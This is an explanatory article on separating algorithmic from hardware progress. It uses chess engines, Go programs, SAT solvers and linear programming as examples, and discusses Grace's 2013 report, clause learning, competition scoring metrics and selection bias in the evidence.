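# Measuring algorithmic progress with chess, Go and SAT

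## What algorithmic progress is, and the three problems used to measure it

Algorithmic progress means that programs achieve more with the same computing power or, equivalently, need less computing power to achieve the same result. Hardware progress is growth in the computing power that a given sum of money buys or that a typical machine of the day has. Both kinds of progress helped the best chess programs go from playing like strong club players in 1980 to beating every human today. Researchers who try to separate the two often study three problems with long public performance records: chess, Go, and Boolean satisfiability (SAT). SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true.

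Suppose a chess program spends 1,000 machine operations on each position it examines and runs on a machine that performs one billion operations a second, so it examines one million positions a second. A programmer then finds a way to get the same information from 500 operations. The new program examines two million positions a second on the same machine. The old program would need a machine twice as fast to do the same. Given the same time for a move, both would then examine the same positions and play the same move, so the algorithmic improvement is equivalent to doubling the computing power.

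Hardware and algorithmic gains can both be measured in doublings, which add when the gains are combined. If machines become eight times as fast over some period (three doublings) and programs become four times as efficient (two doublings), the new program on the new machine does 32 times the work of the old program on the old machine in the same time, which is five doublings. In doublings, the algorithmic gain is two-thirds as large as the hardware gain and two-fifths of the total.

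The equality is exact only if the new machine is twice as fast at everything the program does. A processor that adds numbers twice as fast but fetches them from memory at the old speed will run the old program less than twice as fast.

### Why forecasters took up the question

Katja Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated the ratio of algorithmic to hardware gains. She wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, and was interested in a future where software does the research that improves software. A software mind can improve as quickly as its algorithms can, and if the improved version then finds the next improvement, the process might reinforce itself. Writers on the subject call this an intelligence explosion. MIRI, in its announcement *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, gave the purpose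 of the data as "intelligence explosion microeconomics", roughly the study of how much further improvement a given investment in improvement returns.

Nobody has a record of software minds improving themselves, so Grace studied how people have improved ordinary algorithms. Grace asked how fast progress is, whether it comes smoothly or in jumps, how much comes from large insights and how much from later tinkering, and how much it helps when groups share what they find. The answers bear fairly directly on the forecast of an intelligence explosion. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably took between half a year and five years to become twice as good, one might expect an intelligence explosion to take about as long. If progress came in large jumps, a single project with a lucky insight could pull ahead of its rivals and perhaps stay ahead.

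Her six areas were SAT solvers (programs that solve SAT formulas), game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (scheduling and similar optimisation problems) and machine learning. She looked for areas where improvement is easy to measure. She estimated software's contribution by subtracting the approximate contribution of hardware from the overall improvement. She found that gains from algorithmic progress had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware progress. If hardware contributed ten doublings, for example, algorithms contributed between five and ten, which is a third to a half of the total.

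This 2013 finding is tentative, and Grace called the report a collection of first glances. For factoring, she could not tell how much of the improvement came from hardware, and she suspected that her physics examples came from people who wanted to display fast progress. She also doubted that historical rates carry over directly to the case she cared about, since machine researchers might be more productive than human ones and would probably attract more investment. Historical rates could instead overstate progress if easily measured qualities improve faster than the vaguer ones people actually want. To get better data, she suggested, among other things, running historical programs on modern machines, which researchers have since done for SAT solvers and chess engines.

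### Chess and Go

A chess engine is a program that plays chess by looking ahead. It generates every legal move from the current position, then every legal reply to each of those moves, and so on. The resulting positions form a tree, and programmers call each position the engine examines a node. A typical position in the middle of a game has about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead, one by each side, leads to 35 × 35 = 1,225 final positions. Looking four moves ahead leads to about 1.5 million.

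No machine can search this tree to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a rule that turns a position into a number. The traditional version counts one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen, then adjusts for things like an exposed king. In most leading engines today, a neural network trained on a large store of positions computes the number instead. The engine then works back up the tree from the positions it evaluated, assuming that each side picks its best move.

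The engine can avoid much of this work. Suppose White has two candidate moves, A and B, and the engine has already found that Black's best reply to A leaves White a pawn ahead. It turns to B, and the first reply it examines wins a knight for Black. The engine can skip the other 34 replies, because Black can always choose the one that wins the knight, which makes B worse than A. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, leads to the same choice of move as the full search.

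The saving depends on the order in which the engine examines moves. If it always examines the best move first, a search four moves deep needs 2,449 final positions instead of 1.5 million, a saving of more than 600-fold. At two moves deep, the count falls only from 1,225 to 69, or about 18-fold. Alpha-beta pruning therefore has no single efficiency gain. The gain grows with the depth of the search, and so with the computing power available. Many algorithmic improvements are like this. The first example, in which a programmer halves the computation needed for each position, is simpler because the gain is the same at every depth.

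This approach worked poorly in Go for decades. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A typical position offers around 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead leads to almost four billion positions. Evaluating those positions was an even bigger obstacle, because nobody found a good hand-written formula for who is winning. Counting stones is a poor guide, since the survival of a whole group may depend on a fight that the players settle dozens of moves later.

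Monte Carlo playouts get round the difficulty. From the position in question the program plays random or nearly random moves for both sides until the game is over, when finding the winner is a matter of counting. It does this many times, and the share of playouts that a side wins serves as the evaluation. From about 2006 programmers combined playouts with a search tree, in a method with the name Monte Carlo tree search. Each cycle has four steps:

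1. The program walks down the tree, preferring moves that have won often so far but with some allowance for moves it has hardly tried.
2. It adds a new position to the tree where the walk ends.
3. It runs a playout from there.
4. It updates the win record of every move along the path.

If move A has won 60 of its first 100 playouts and move B 45, most of the following playouts will begin with A and only an occasional one with B. More playouts make the win records more reliable and the play stronger. The computing power needed grows almost in proportion to the number of playouts, so Grace could use playouts per move as a good stand-in for computing power. Later Go programs, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo, added trained neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions.

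In both games, strength shows only in results against opponents, and the usual scale for it is the Elo rating. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, the formula predicts

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect 0.50. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64 and a lead of 200 points gives 0.76. An expected score is not quite a chance of winning: a player can average 0.75 by winning three games in four and losing the fourth, or by winning half the games and drawing the rest. Only the difference d enters the formula, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, and a rating has a meaning only relative to the pool of players who produced it.

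The scale lets researchers convert match results into doublings of computing power. Suppose a new engine scores 64% against its predecessor on identical machines, and the predecessor scores 64% against a copy of itself with half the computing power. Both advantages are worth 100 points, so the algorithmic gain between the two engines is equivalent to about one doubling.

### Boolean satisfiability

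A SAT formula contains variables, each of which can be true or false. Solvers usually take it as a list of clauses. A clause joins literals with "or", a literal being a variable or its negation, and the formula is true when every clause contains at least one true literal. Here is a formula with three variables and four clauses:

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

Three variables allow eight assignments of true and false. One could try them all, but reasoning is quicker. If x were false, the first clause would require y to be true and the second would require y to be false, so x must be true. The third clause then requires z to be true, and the fourth requires y to be false. The formula is therefore satisfiable, and the only assignment that satisfies it has x true, y false and z true.

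SAT is useful in practice because people can write real problems as formulas. For example, an engineer who has redesigned a circuit can express as a formula the statement "there is an input on which the old and new circuits give different outputs". If a solver finds a satisfying assignment, that assignment is such an input, and the engineer has found a bug. If the solver proves that no satisfying assignment exists, the circuits agree on every input. The engineer often hopes for this second result, but to prove it the solver must rule out all 2ⁿ assignments of the n variables.

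SAT is NP-complete. It belongs to the class NP because anyone can check a proposed assignment quickly by going through the clauses, and it is complete because every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be quickly translated into SAT. A method that solved every SAT formula in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length) would therefore do the same for thousands of other problems in scheduling, packing and design. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. But NP-completeness concerns only the hardest formulas of each length. A formula from a particular circuit may or may not be hard, and NP-completeness doesn't limit how much solvers can improve on the formulas that engineers write.

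The classic systematic method is DPLL, named after the initials of Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed it in the early 1960s. It is a backtracking search that starts by picking a variable and giving it a value. The solver then looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false and makes the remaining literal true, which may force further values in the same way. This step is called unit propagation. If some clause has only false literals, the solver has reached a conflict. It goes back to the most recent choice for which it has tried only one value, undoes everything since, and tries the other value. If both values of the first choice fail, the formula is unsatisfiable. On the formula above, a solver that starts with x false reaches a conflict immediately, switches x to true, and finds the solution by propagation alone.

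DPLL has no memory of why a branch failed. If the cause of a conflict lies in an early choice, the solver may vary the later choices for a very long time and run into the same conflict under each combination. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which arrived in the mid-1990s with a solver called GRASP, removes much of this repetition. Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008), in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, work through an example with six clauses, given here with letters for their numbered variables:

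- (q or r or not s)
- (r or not t)
- (s or t or u)
- (not u or not v)
- (p or not u or not w)
- (v or w)

The solver has set p to false as its second choice and q to false as its third. Its first and fourth choices set variables that do not appear in these clauses. Its fifth choice sets r to false, which triggers propagation. With q and r false, the first clause makes s false, and the second makes t false. The third clause then makes u true. Because u is true, the fourth clause makes v false, and because p is false as well, the fifth makes w false. Both literals of the last clause are now false, which is a conflict.

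DPLL would switch r to true and continue. A CDCL solver first traces the conflict back, starting with the clause that failed, (v or w). The variable v was false because of (not u or not v), so the solver combines the two clauses by a rule called resolution. When one clause contains a variable and the other contains its negation, resolution drops both and joins the rest into a new clause, here (not u or w). The variable w was false because of (p or not u or not w), and combining again gives (p or not u). The solver stops here because only one variable in this clause, u, got its value after the fifth choice. It adds (p or not u) to the formula as a learned clause. The learned clause follows from the original clauses, so it excludes no solution. It means that p cannot be false while u is true, whatever the values of q and r.

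The learned clause also determines how far to go back. The solver returns to its second choice, p false, and discards the third, fourth and fifth. The clause (p or not u) then forces u to be false, and the search continues. The solver will not try this combination again as long as it keeps the clause.

According to Marques-Silva and colleagues, this learning scheme had stayed essentially the same since GRASP, while much of the later work went into other parts of the solver. Solvers after 2001 store clauses in "lazy" data structures, which avoid accessing every clause each time a variable changes. They choose the next variable by quick rules that use feedback from the search, restart every so often while keeping learned clauses, and delete some of those clauses to save memory. Algorithmic progress includes both reducing the number of steps in a search, as clause learning does, and reducing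 the time each step takes, as lazy data structures do.

Researchers have not settled why the combination works so well. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) note in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that CDCL solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses from hardware verification, software analysis and planning. The solvers still fail on some quite small formulas. One well-known family states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. These formulas are plainly false, but every resolution proof of this is enormously long, and a CDCL solver in effect works by resolution. Researchers have proposed several properties that might distinguish the easy formulas, but none accounts for every case. The ratio of clauses to variables predicts difficulty for random formulas but hardly at all for industrial ones. Formulas that decompose into a narrow chain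 of parts are provably easy, but solvers also handle many industrial formulas that are far from narrow.

Singh and colleagues show that a formula has a short proof if it splits into simple chunks and a short summary of what the earlier chunks imply is enough to carry the reasoning into the next one. They also show that formulas about the addition of floating-point numbers (the format in which computers store decimals) split in this way. But their theorem concerns an idealised solver that always makes the right choices, so it explains why short proofs exist better than it explains how real solvers find them. No one can yet predict from theory how long a solver will need for a given industrial formula, or how much time next year's solver will save. Researchers have to time solvers on a collection of formulas, and the rate of progress they measure depends on the formulas they chose.

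## Choosing a problem to track

A researcher measuring algorithmic progress has to choose a problem before choosing the formulas or opponents to test programs on. The problem should have a long record of results, because a short record may cover only a single good idea or a quiet spell. Grace found that the best chess programs gained a fairly steady 50 Elo points a year from 1985 to 2007, but that virtually all the gain between 2006 and 2013 seemed to come in one jump. A researcher with data from only the later years would have missed the earlier steady trend.

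The measure also has to mean the same thing over the decades. On one chess rating list, all the top engines lost around 200 points at the start of 2012. Grace suspected that the list's keepers had changed how they calculated ratings, since the engines had not become weaker.

Results should be public and include failures. The SAT competition, which began in 2002, publishes the time each solver took on each formula and records when a solver ran out of time or memory. The 2007 competition produced 78,507 such results on fixed hardware. It also helps if old programs still run, because a researcher can then time old and new programs on the same machine instead of guessing how much of the improvement came from hardware.

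The problem should be hard enough to leave room for improvement. João Marques-Silva timed five SAT solvers released between 1994 and 2008 on nine formulas, and Grace reprints the results. One formula took the 1994 solver 311 seconds and the 1996 solver 0.02 seconds. After that, times on this formula were too short to show which solver was better. All five solvers failed to solve two other formulas within the limit of 1,800 seconds. A whole problem can also have a limit on how far any method can improve. In lossless data compression, no method can on average use fewer bits than the information content of the data, so files cannot keep shrinking at a steady rate.

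Finally, the problem should be useful beyond itself, so that progress on it tells us something about other problems.

Two more problems with long records make a good comparison with chess, Go and SAT. Integer factoring means finding the prime numbers whose product is a given whole number, and the security of the widely used RSA encryption method depends on its being hard. Linear programming means choosing quantities, such as how much of each product a factory makes, so as to minimise a cost or maximise a profit, where the cost and all the constraints are weighted sums of the quantities. For many researchers, according to Bixby, in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, the modern subject started with the work of George Dantzig in 1947. The five problems meet the criteria roughly as follows:

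| | Chess | Go | SAT | Factoring | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long record | Good: ratings from the 1960s | Fair: rough before 2005 | Good: timings from 1994 | Good: from the 1970s | Good: comparable timings from 1988 |
| Stable measure | Fair: rating lists change | Fair: handicaps, ranks and ratings | Fair: the formulas change | Poor: effort per record grows | Good: time to a proven best solution |
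| Public results | Good | Good | Good | Good | Fair: many come from vendors |
| Surviving programs | Good | Fair: DeepMind never released AlphaGo | Good | Fair: record runs cost too much to repeat | Fair: old versions are commercial |
| Room to improve | Fair: top engines often draw | Good | Good | Good | Fair: large models already solve quickly |
| Use beyond itself | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair: mainly cryptography | Good |

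Factoring records are measured in digits, which mean the same in every decade. The record grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to more than 220 by 2013. But record-setters may take as long as they like, and the computing time behind a record rose about ten-thousand-fold after 1990, so the growth reflects more machines and longer runs as well as better algorithms. Grace would have preferred to know how many digits people could factor in a fixed time.

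David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, warned that data on Go programs are poor for the years before they began to play on the KGS online server, because they seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

Linear programming has the cleanest measure, but it may have little room left for improvement. According to slides by Gurobi Optimization (2017), a company that sells optimisation solvers, practitioners consider linear programming a solved problem.

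### What SAT and chess stand for

SAT is useful because people translate other problems into it. In planning, for example, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Suppose a robot has to move a box from room A to room B. The translation has a variable for every possible action and every fact at each step. Let c mean that the robot carries the box from A to B at step 1, a that the box is in A at step 1, and b that it is in B at step 2. The clause (not c or a) then means that the robot can carry the box out of A only if the box is there, and (not c or b) means that carrying it puts it in B. Other clauses describe the starting situation and the goal, and prevent anything from moving unless an action moves it. Any satisfying assignment gives a plan. If there is none, the program allows one more step and tries again.

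In a 2013 online discussion of Grace's report, a participant recalled that planning researchers once got roughly tenfold speed-ups by translating their problems into SAT and running a SAT solver, and that specialised planning programs caught up within about a year. Advances in SAT can therefore help people who have never worked on SAT. However, planning formulas have their own structure, so a change that halves the solving time for circuit formulas may not speed up planning formulas at all.

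Chess has little direct use, and the case for its wider interest rests on an analogy with the fruit fly Drosophila. Geneticists learned much about heredity from the fly, which is cheap to keep and breeds quickly, and some AI researchers hoped chess would be similarly useful to them. The rules are short, anyone can see who won, and people regarded good play as a sign of intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, credited the comparison to the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod. L. Stephen Coles, whose chart of early chess ratings Grace reprints, used it in the title of an article on computer chess.

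In 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed like a genetics in which everyone bred fruit flies for racing. Such a field would produce some science, but mostly fast flies. He thought that competition and publicity had crowded out the use of chess to study intelligence.

This matters less to someone who only wants to measure how fast programs improve, since competitions leave a good record of speed. It becomes a bigger problem if they apply the result to a problem that has no competitions.

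### Selection bias

In the 2013 discussion, one reader asked why Grace's areas were natural ones to look at. The reader wrote that most of the problems seemed general and of wide interest, but that chess and Go seemed mainly to show what happens when people put a lot of work into a narrow problem. Another participant replied that the choice had probably depended largely on which data were easiest to get.

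Starting with problems whose data is easy to get is reasonable, but those problems are not a random sample. People keep records of problems they care about, and they are more likely to organise a competition if they expect the entries to improve. People can also keep citing the resulting estimates for years without rechecking them. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated Grace's comparison of algorithms with hardware "with low confidence", adding that the group had not recently examined the topic carefully.

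Grace herself had warned that the best-known algorithmic problems may be well known because progress on them has been unusually fast or unusually slow. Authors may also pick examples that support a case, such as a request for funding, so she advised paying attention to their motives. She trusted competitions more than retrospective surveys, because a survey's author already knows which problems have become easy. For the same reason, she preferred problems that people had singled out early to problems they had picked after seeing some progress.

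Her SAT data show how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. She compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted formulas that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. On average, they took 19% less time per year, which is about 0.3 doublings in speed. The formula whose time fell from 311 seconds to 0.02 gained almost 14 doublings in two years, but Marques-Silva had chosen it as one of several examples of fast progress. Selection may not explain the whole difference, since clause learning arrived between the 1994 and 1996 solvers and those two years may have been exceptional. It is also unclear whether he ran all the solvers on the same hardware.

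Competitions have biases too. Organisers might keep a formula for another year because they expect it to stay at a useful level of difficulty, which would leave out some of the formulas whose solving times changed most. Grace also averaged each formula's later time as a fraction of its earlier time, and found that this understates progress because it gives too much weight to formulas that were solved unusually fast in the earlier year. If a formula normally takes ten seconds but a lucky run in 2007 took one, an ordinary ten-second run in 2009 would look like a tenfold slowdown.

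Grace worried that easily measured qualities improve faster than the ones people want, particularly when developers use the measurements to guide their work. In voice recognition, her example, it is fairly easy to test a program's accuracy in one setting, but much harder to measure the range of settings in which it works well, weighted by how much people want to use it in each. Developers also sometimes give up speed to make programs general and simple to maintain, and she could not tell whether this trade-off raises or lowers the measured rate of improvement.

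She thought a biased sample could still be useful. A trend that holds over a wide range of problems probably holds outside that range too, and a sample of successes indicates how fast progress can be at the high end.

### The 82-year computation

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Its main example came from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin. A large linear program for production planning would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, which is about 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. Sherry and Thompson quote the council's passage in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*.

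The figure of 82 years is an extrapolation. Slides by Gurobi Optimization (2015) describe what appears to be the same model, with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The first version of the solver CPLEX, from 1988, took 29.8 days to solve it on a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4, a processor from the early 2000s. The 1997 version took 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, making it about 43,500 times as fast as the first. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to account for the slower hardware of 1988 gives 29,800 days, or about 82 years.

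If this is the same model, the algorithmic factor was measured by running old and new programs on the same machine. But the 82 years is an extrapolation to a 1988 computer, which might not have had enough memory for the model.

The gap between algorithms and hardware also looks smaller when counted in doublings. The algorithmic gain of 43,000 times is 15.4 doublings and the hardware gain of 1,000 times is about 10, so algorithms contributed about one and a half times as much as hardware. That is still well above Grace's estimate for her six areas, where algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware.

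The way the model was chosen is a problem. Grace thought it very likely that someone had picked it because it showed a large speed-up. Nobody looking for a test case in 1988 would have picked a model that took decades to solve. It became a good example of progress once a program could solve it in a minute, while models that still couldn't be solved in a reasonable time would have been passed over.

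Broader figures for linear programming are much lower. *Future perspectives of optimization* (Grötschel, 2014) reproduces estimates by Robert Bixby, a co-founder of the companies behind CPLEX and Gurobi. Bixby put the gain between 1988 and 2004 at a factor of 3,300 from algorithms and 1,600 from machines. These are 11.7 and 10.6 doublings, so the two contributed almost equally. The algorithmic factor is about a thirteenth of the one for the production-planning model, and it may still overstate progress, because it compares one old method with the best of three newer ones. A user who doesn't know in advance which will be fastest has to guess or run all three. The end year also matters, since Grace found little further improvement in Bixby's figures between 2004 and 2011.

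Speed-ups vary widely even among models of the same kind. In one set of tests on nine military airlift models, which differ mainly in size, the 2002 version of CPLEX was 4 times as fast as the 1988 version on the smallest model and about 1,700 times as fast on the largest. Both figures are correct, so an author who chooses between them after seeing the results can make progress look slow or very fast.

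A larger test set removes this kind of choice, but only within a field. Mixed integer programming is linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Grötschel shows a 29,530-fold gain between the 1991 and 2008 versions of CPLEX. Grace says the tests covered 1,852 real-world models, so no single success can account for the result. But Grace also pointed out that people had drawn attention to mixed integer programming because it had improved so much, so the field itself was selected for its progress.

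### A survey of 113 algorithm families

To learn how typical such fields are, researchers have to choose problems without first looking at their progress. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, came closer to this by taking their problems from textbooks. They compared the courses at 20 leading computer science departments and settled on 11 areas, from cryptography to bioinformatics. In each area they took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57 books. They listed problems from the chapters and headings, then searched more than 1,137 research papers for algorithms for each problem.

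Sherry and Thompson compiled 113 algorithm families, each consisting of all the algorithms that solve the same problem. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if it lowered the family's worst-case asymptotic complexity. This is how the number of steps grows with the input size n for the hardest input of each size, ignoring constant factors. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

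One example is finding the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, the first algorithm, from 1977, needs on the order of n³ steps. Improvements over the next two years reduced this to n² and then n log n, and in 1982 Kadane found an algorithm that needs only about n. The total improvement is a factor of n², which is a million (about 20 doublings) for a list of 1,000 numbers and a trillion (about 40 doublings) for a list of a million. The rate of progress therefore depends on the length of the list.

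The same holds across the survey. Sherry and Thompson could calculate yearly rates for 110 families, and they compared them with the growth of processor performance on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017:

| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

In the median family, algorithms improved faster than hardware only once the input size reached about a trillion. Just under half the families improved little or not at all, even for large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone replaced an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one. Someone could therefore support almost any claim about algorithmic progress by choosing a particular family. Sherry and Thompson make this objection to the council's report, which generalized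 from linear solvers to many areas.

Their results seem fairly robust to how they drew the boundaries between families. The earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, used 128 families and found that 17%, 30% and 45% of them improved faster than hardware at the three problem sizes. Textbooks may still favour algorithms that improved, because their authors like problems with instructive algorithms. Using books from every decade probably helps, since an author in the 1960s could not know what people would discover later.

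Ignoring constant factors is another possible source of error. Some methods for multiplying matrices have excellent asymptotic complexity but such large constants that nobody uses them. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing the number of steps, including constants, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. Including the constants barely changed the gains. They could not rule out larger constants in the remaining families, where complicated algorithms may be both less efficient and harder to analyze.

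For chess, Go and SAT, the worst-case measure is a bigger obstacle. The survey covers only problems with exact solutions that an algorithm is guaranteed to find, so it leaves out game playing, where usually nobody can verify that a move is the best. SAT does have exact solutions, but known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Sherry and Thompson treated replacing one exponential algorithm with another as no effective improvement, because both are too slow for large inputs. By that rule, clause learning would not count as an improvement, even though it lets engineers solve formulas they could not solve before. Linear programming has a similar difficulty, because the simplex method, long the standard way to solve linear programs, can take exponential time on specially constructed models but is usually fast on real ones.

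Sherry and Thompson used the worst case because it requires no assumption about which inputs people will have, and because research papers report it most often. This choice makes 113 algorithm families comparable but leaves out much of the practical progress. Better use of memory or parallel processors counts only if it also reduces the total work.

The choice of measure may also explain why Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent jumps, whereas Grace found mostly incremental gains that formed a fairly smooth curve. An improvement in asymptotic complexity is a jump by definition. The small improvements that programmers make between jumps show up in solving times and game results, but not in Sherry and Thompson's survey.

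## Choosing a scale and a set of test cases

Solving times and game results reflect small improvements, but a researcher still has to choose which number to graph. The same history can look steady, explosive or stalled depending on that choice.

Suppose a chess engine becomes six times as fast every five years. According to a 1991 estimate by Levy and Newborn, which Grace cites, a sixfold gain in speed lets an engine search about one level deeper, where a level is one move by one side. An engine that starts at one million nodes per move and a depth of ten levels then reaches 216 million nodes and 13 levels after 15 years. A graph of nodes curves sharply upward, because 180 million of the new nodes arrive in the last five years, while a graph of depth is a straight line. Elo ratings rise in a straight line only if every level adds the same number of points. Ken Thompson found in experiments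 with his engine Belle that levels beyond about the seventh added less than earlier ones, so the Elo graph would flatten.

Grace concluded that progress that slows down on one scale always speeds up on some other scale, so the choice of scale has to depend on the purpose. For forecasting whether self-improvement would accelerate, she thought it was probably best to measure the output in the same way as the input. If the input is computing power, the natural measure is doublings.

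Percentages are more intuitive but easy to misread. A translation program that goes from 90% to 91% accuracy eliminates a tenth of its errors, while one that goes from 30% to 31% eliminates only one in 70. Similarly, a gain of 100 Elo points raises a chess engine's expected score from 0.50 to 0.64 against an opponent that was its equal, but only from 0.91 to 0.95 against one that was already 400 points weaker. If a researcher tracks an engine's score against one fixed opponent, progress will appear to stall as the score approaches 1, even if the engine keeps improving at the same rate.

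### Solving time and instances solved

SAT researchers call each formula in a test an instance and the whole collection a test set. If two solvers both finish an instance, their times are easy to compare. Often one doesn't finish, so competitions set a time limit, currently 5,000 seconds in the main track, and count the instances each solver solves within it.

The count changes only when an instance crosses the limit. Cutting a solver's time on one instance from 5,100 seconds to 4,900 adds one to its count, but cutting it from 4,900 seconds to 5 adds nothing. The count also depends on how hard the test set is. The winner of the 2026 main track solved 276 instances, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), while the 2025 winner had solved 327 out of 400. The organisers used a different test set, so the two counts are not comparable and the drop does not mean that solvers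 got worse.

To give speed some weight, the SAT Competition (2025) ranks solvers by PAR-2, the average running time over all instances, with each unsolved instance counted as twice the time limit. Failures still dominate the score. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 2,265 seconds for the main-track winner and 2,423 for the runner-up. The winner failed on 73 instances, at 10,000 seconds each, which makes up about 81% of its score. The runner-up failed on six more, which accounts for about 95% of the gap.

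Speed can still decide a close contest. Among solvers that run on many processor cores, the one that placed third on satisfiable instances solved 172. The two ranked above it solved 171 and 169 but took less time. Ranking by the number of instances solved would have put the third-place solver first.

### Averaging the speed-ups

Suppose an old solver takes 1, 10, 100 and 10,000 seconds on four instances. A new solver takes just as long on the first three but cuts the last to 1,000 seconds. There are at least three reasonable ways to express the improvement:

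| Measure | Old solver | New solver | Reduction | Doublings in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 10,111 s | 1,111 s | 89% | 3.2 |
| Mean ratio of new time to old | 1 | 0.775 | 22.5% | 0.4 |
| Geometric mean of the times | 56 s | 32 s | 44% | 0.8 |

Total time is the right measure for someone who has exactly these four instances to solve and wants to know how much sooner they will finish. It depends almost entirely on the slowest instance. If the new solver had instead solved the other three a thousand times as fast, total time would have fallen by only about 1%.

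The mean ratio suits someone who spent equal time on each kind of instance with the old solver. For example, a workload might have 10,000 instances like the first, 1,000 like the second, 100 like the third and one like the fourth, with each group taking the old solver 10,000 seconds. The new solver reduces the total time from 40,000 seconds to 31,000, a 22.5% reduction.

The geometric mean (here the fourth root of the product of the four times) measures how many doublings in speed the new solver gained on an average instance. It gained 3.3 doublings on one instance and none on the other three, an average of 0.8. This measure gives a cut from 1 second to 0.1 the same weight as a cut from 10,000 to 1,000, although few users would notice the first.

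The geometric mean is also safer for a chain of comparisons over several years. If the next release lost the improvement and went back to the old times, the mean ratio for that step would be 3.25. Multiplying it by the earlier 0.775 gives 2.5, as if the solver had become two and a half times slower than at the start. The geometric means for the two steps, 0.56 and 1.78, multiply to 1.

### The SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011

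Grace used the mean ratio to analyze three SAT competitions. The solving times of the instances she compared ranged over six orders of magnitude, so the total time would have depended almost entirely on the slowest few. She could compare 189 of the 1,294 industrial and handcrafted instances.

The mean ratio over two years was 0.65, which corresponds to the earlier figure of 19% less time per year. Most ratios were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, but running time changed by less than 1% for about 6% of the instances, and a few took two to ten times as long as before.

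Solving times also fell much faster from 2009 to 2011, by 36% a year, than from 2007 to 2009, when they fell by 13% a year. The organisers switched to different computers for 2011, with a slightly lower clock speed but more memory and a larger cache. Grace thought the difference in progress was probably too big for the new hardware to explain.

The mix of instances changed as well, and slow instances improved more:

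| Best time in the earlier competition | Instances | Time reduction per year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 20 | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 59 | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 110 | 24% |

Slow instances made up 53% of the comparisons in the first interval and 73% in the second, but every group improved faster in the second interval. With the first interval's mix of these three groups, the second interval's rate would have been about 32% a year instead of 36%, so the change in mix explains little of the difference between the two intervals' rates.

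Noise in the earlier times, such as the lucky fast runs mentioned before, is a bigger problem. Suppose solvers make no progress, and every instance takes either 5 or 20 seconds, with equal chances each year. The ratio of the later time to the earlier one then has a 50% chance of being 1, a 25% chance of being 4 and a 25% chance of being ¼. Its mean is about 1.56, so solvers would seem to have become 56% slower. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1, which correctly shows no change.

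The same noise can make progress seem faster on hard instances. In this example, the mean ratio is 0.625 for instances that first took 20 seconds and 2.5 for those that first took 5 seconds. A researcher who sorted the instances by their first running time would find fast progress on "hard" instances and decline on "easy" ones, even though all the instances are alike. This may explain some of the pattern in Grace's table, although the noise would have to be very large to produce all of it. Repeated runs would help. According to *SAT Race 2015*, an account of that year's competition, the organisers ran each solver five times on every main-track instance, whereas earlier competitions had used a single run.

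Grace left out instances that nobody solved in one of the two years, since they have no ratio. This excludes some of the largest gains. In the timings by Marques-Silva that she reprints, solvers tended to go straight from failing on an instance to solving it in a modest time. The 1994 solver had not solved one instance after 1,800 seconds, while the 1996 solver solved it in about 4 seconds.

She also compared the times of a virtual best solver, an imaginary program that matches the fastest entrant on every instance. No user has this program, and its times can fall just because more teams enter.

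### Random formulas and the critical ratio

Competitions also include random formulas, which the organisers generate afresh each time. Most random formulas are easy, so the organisers have to aim for the hard ones. A clause of three literals is false for one in eight ways of setting its variables. Any given assignment therefore satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, and a random formula with n variables and m clauses has on average

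2ⁿ × (7/8)^m

satisfying assignments. With 100 variables and 200 clauses, that is about three billion billion, and a solver can hardly miss one. With 800 clauses, the average is practically zero. Such a formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable, and a solver that tries to satisfy it runs into conflicts early, which makes the proof comparatively short.

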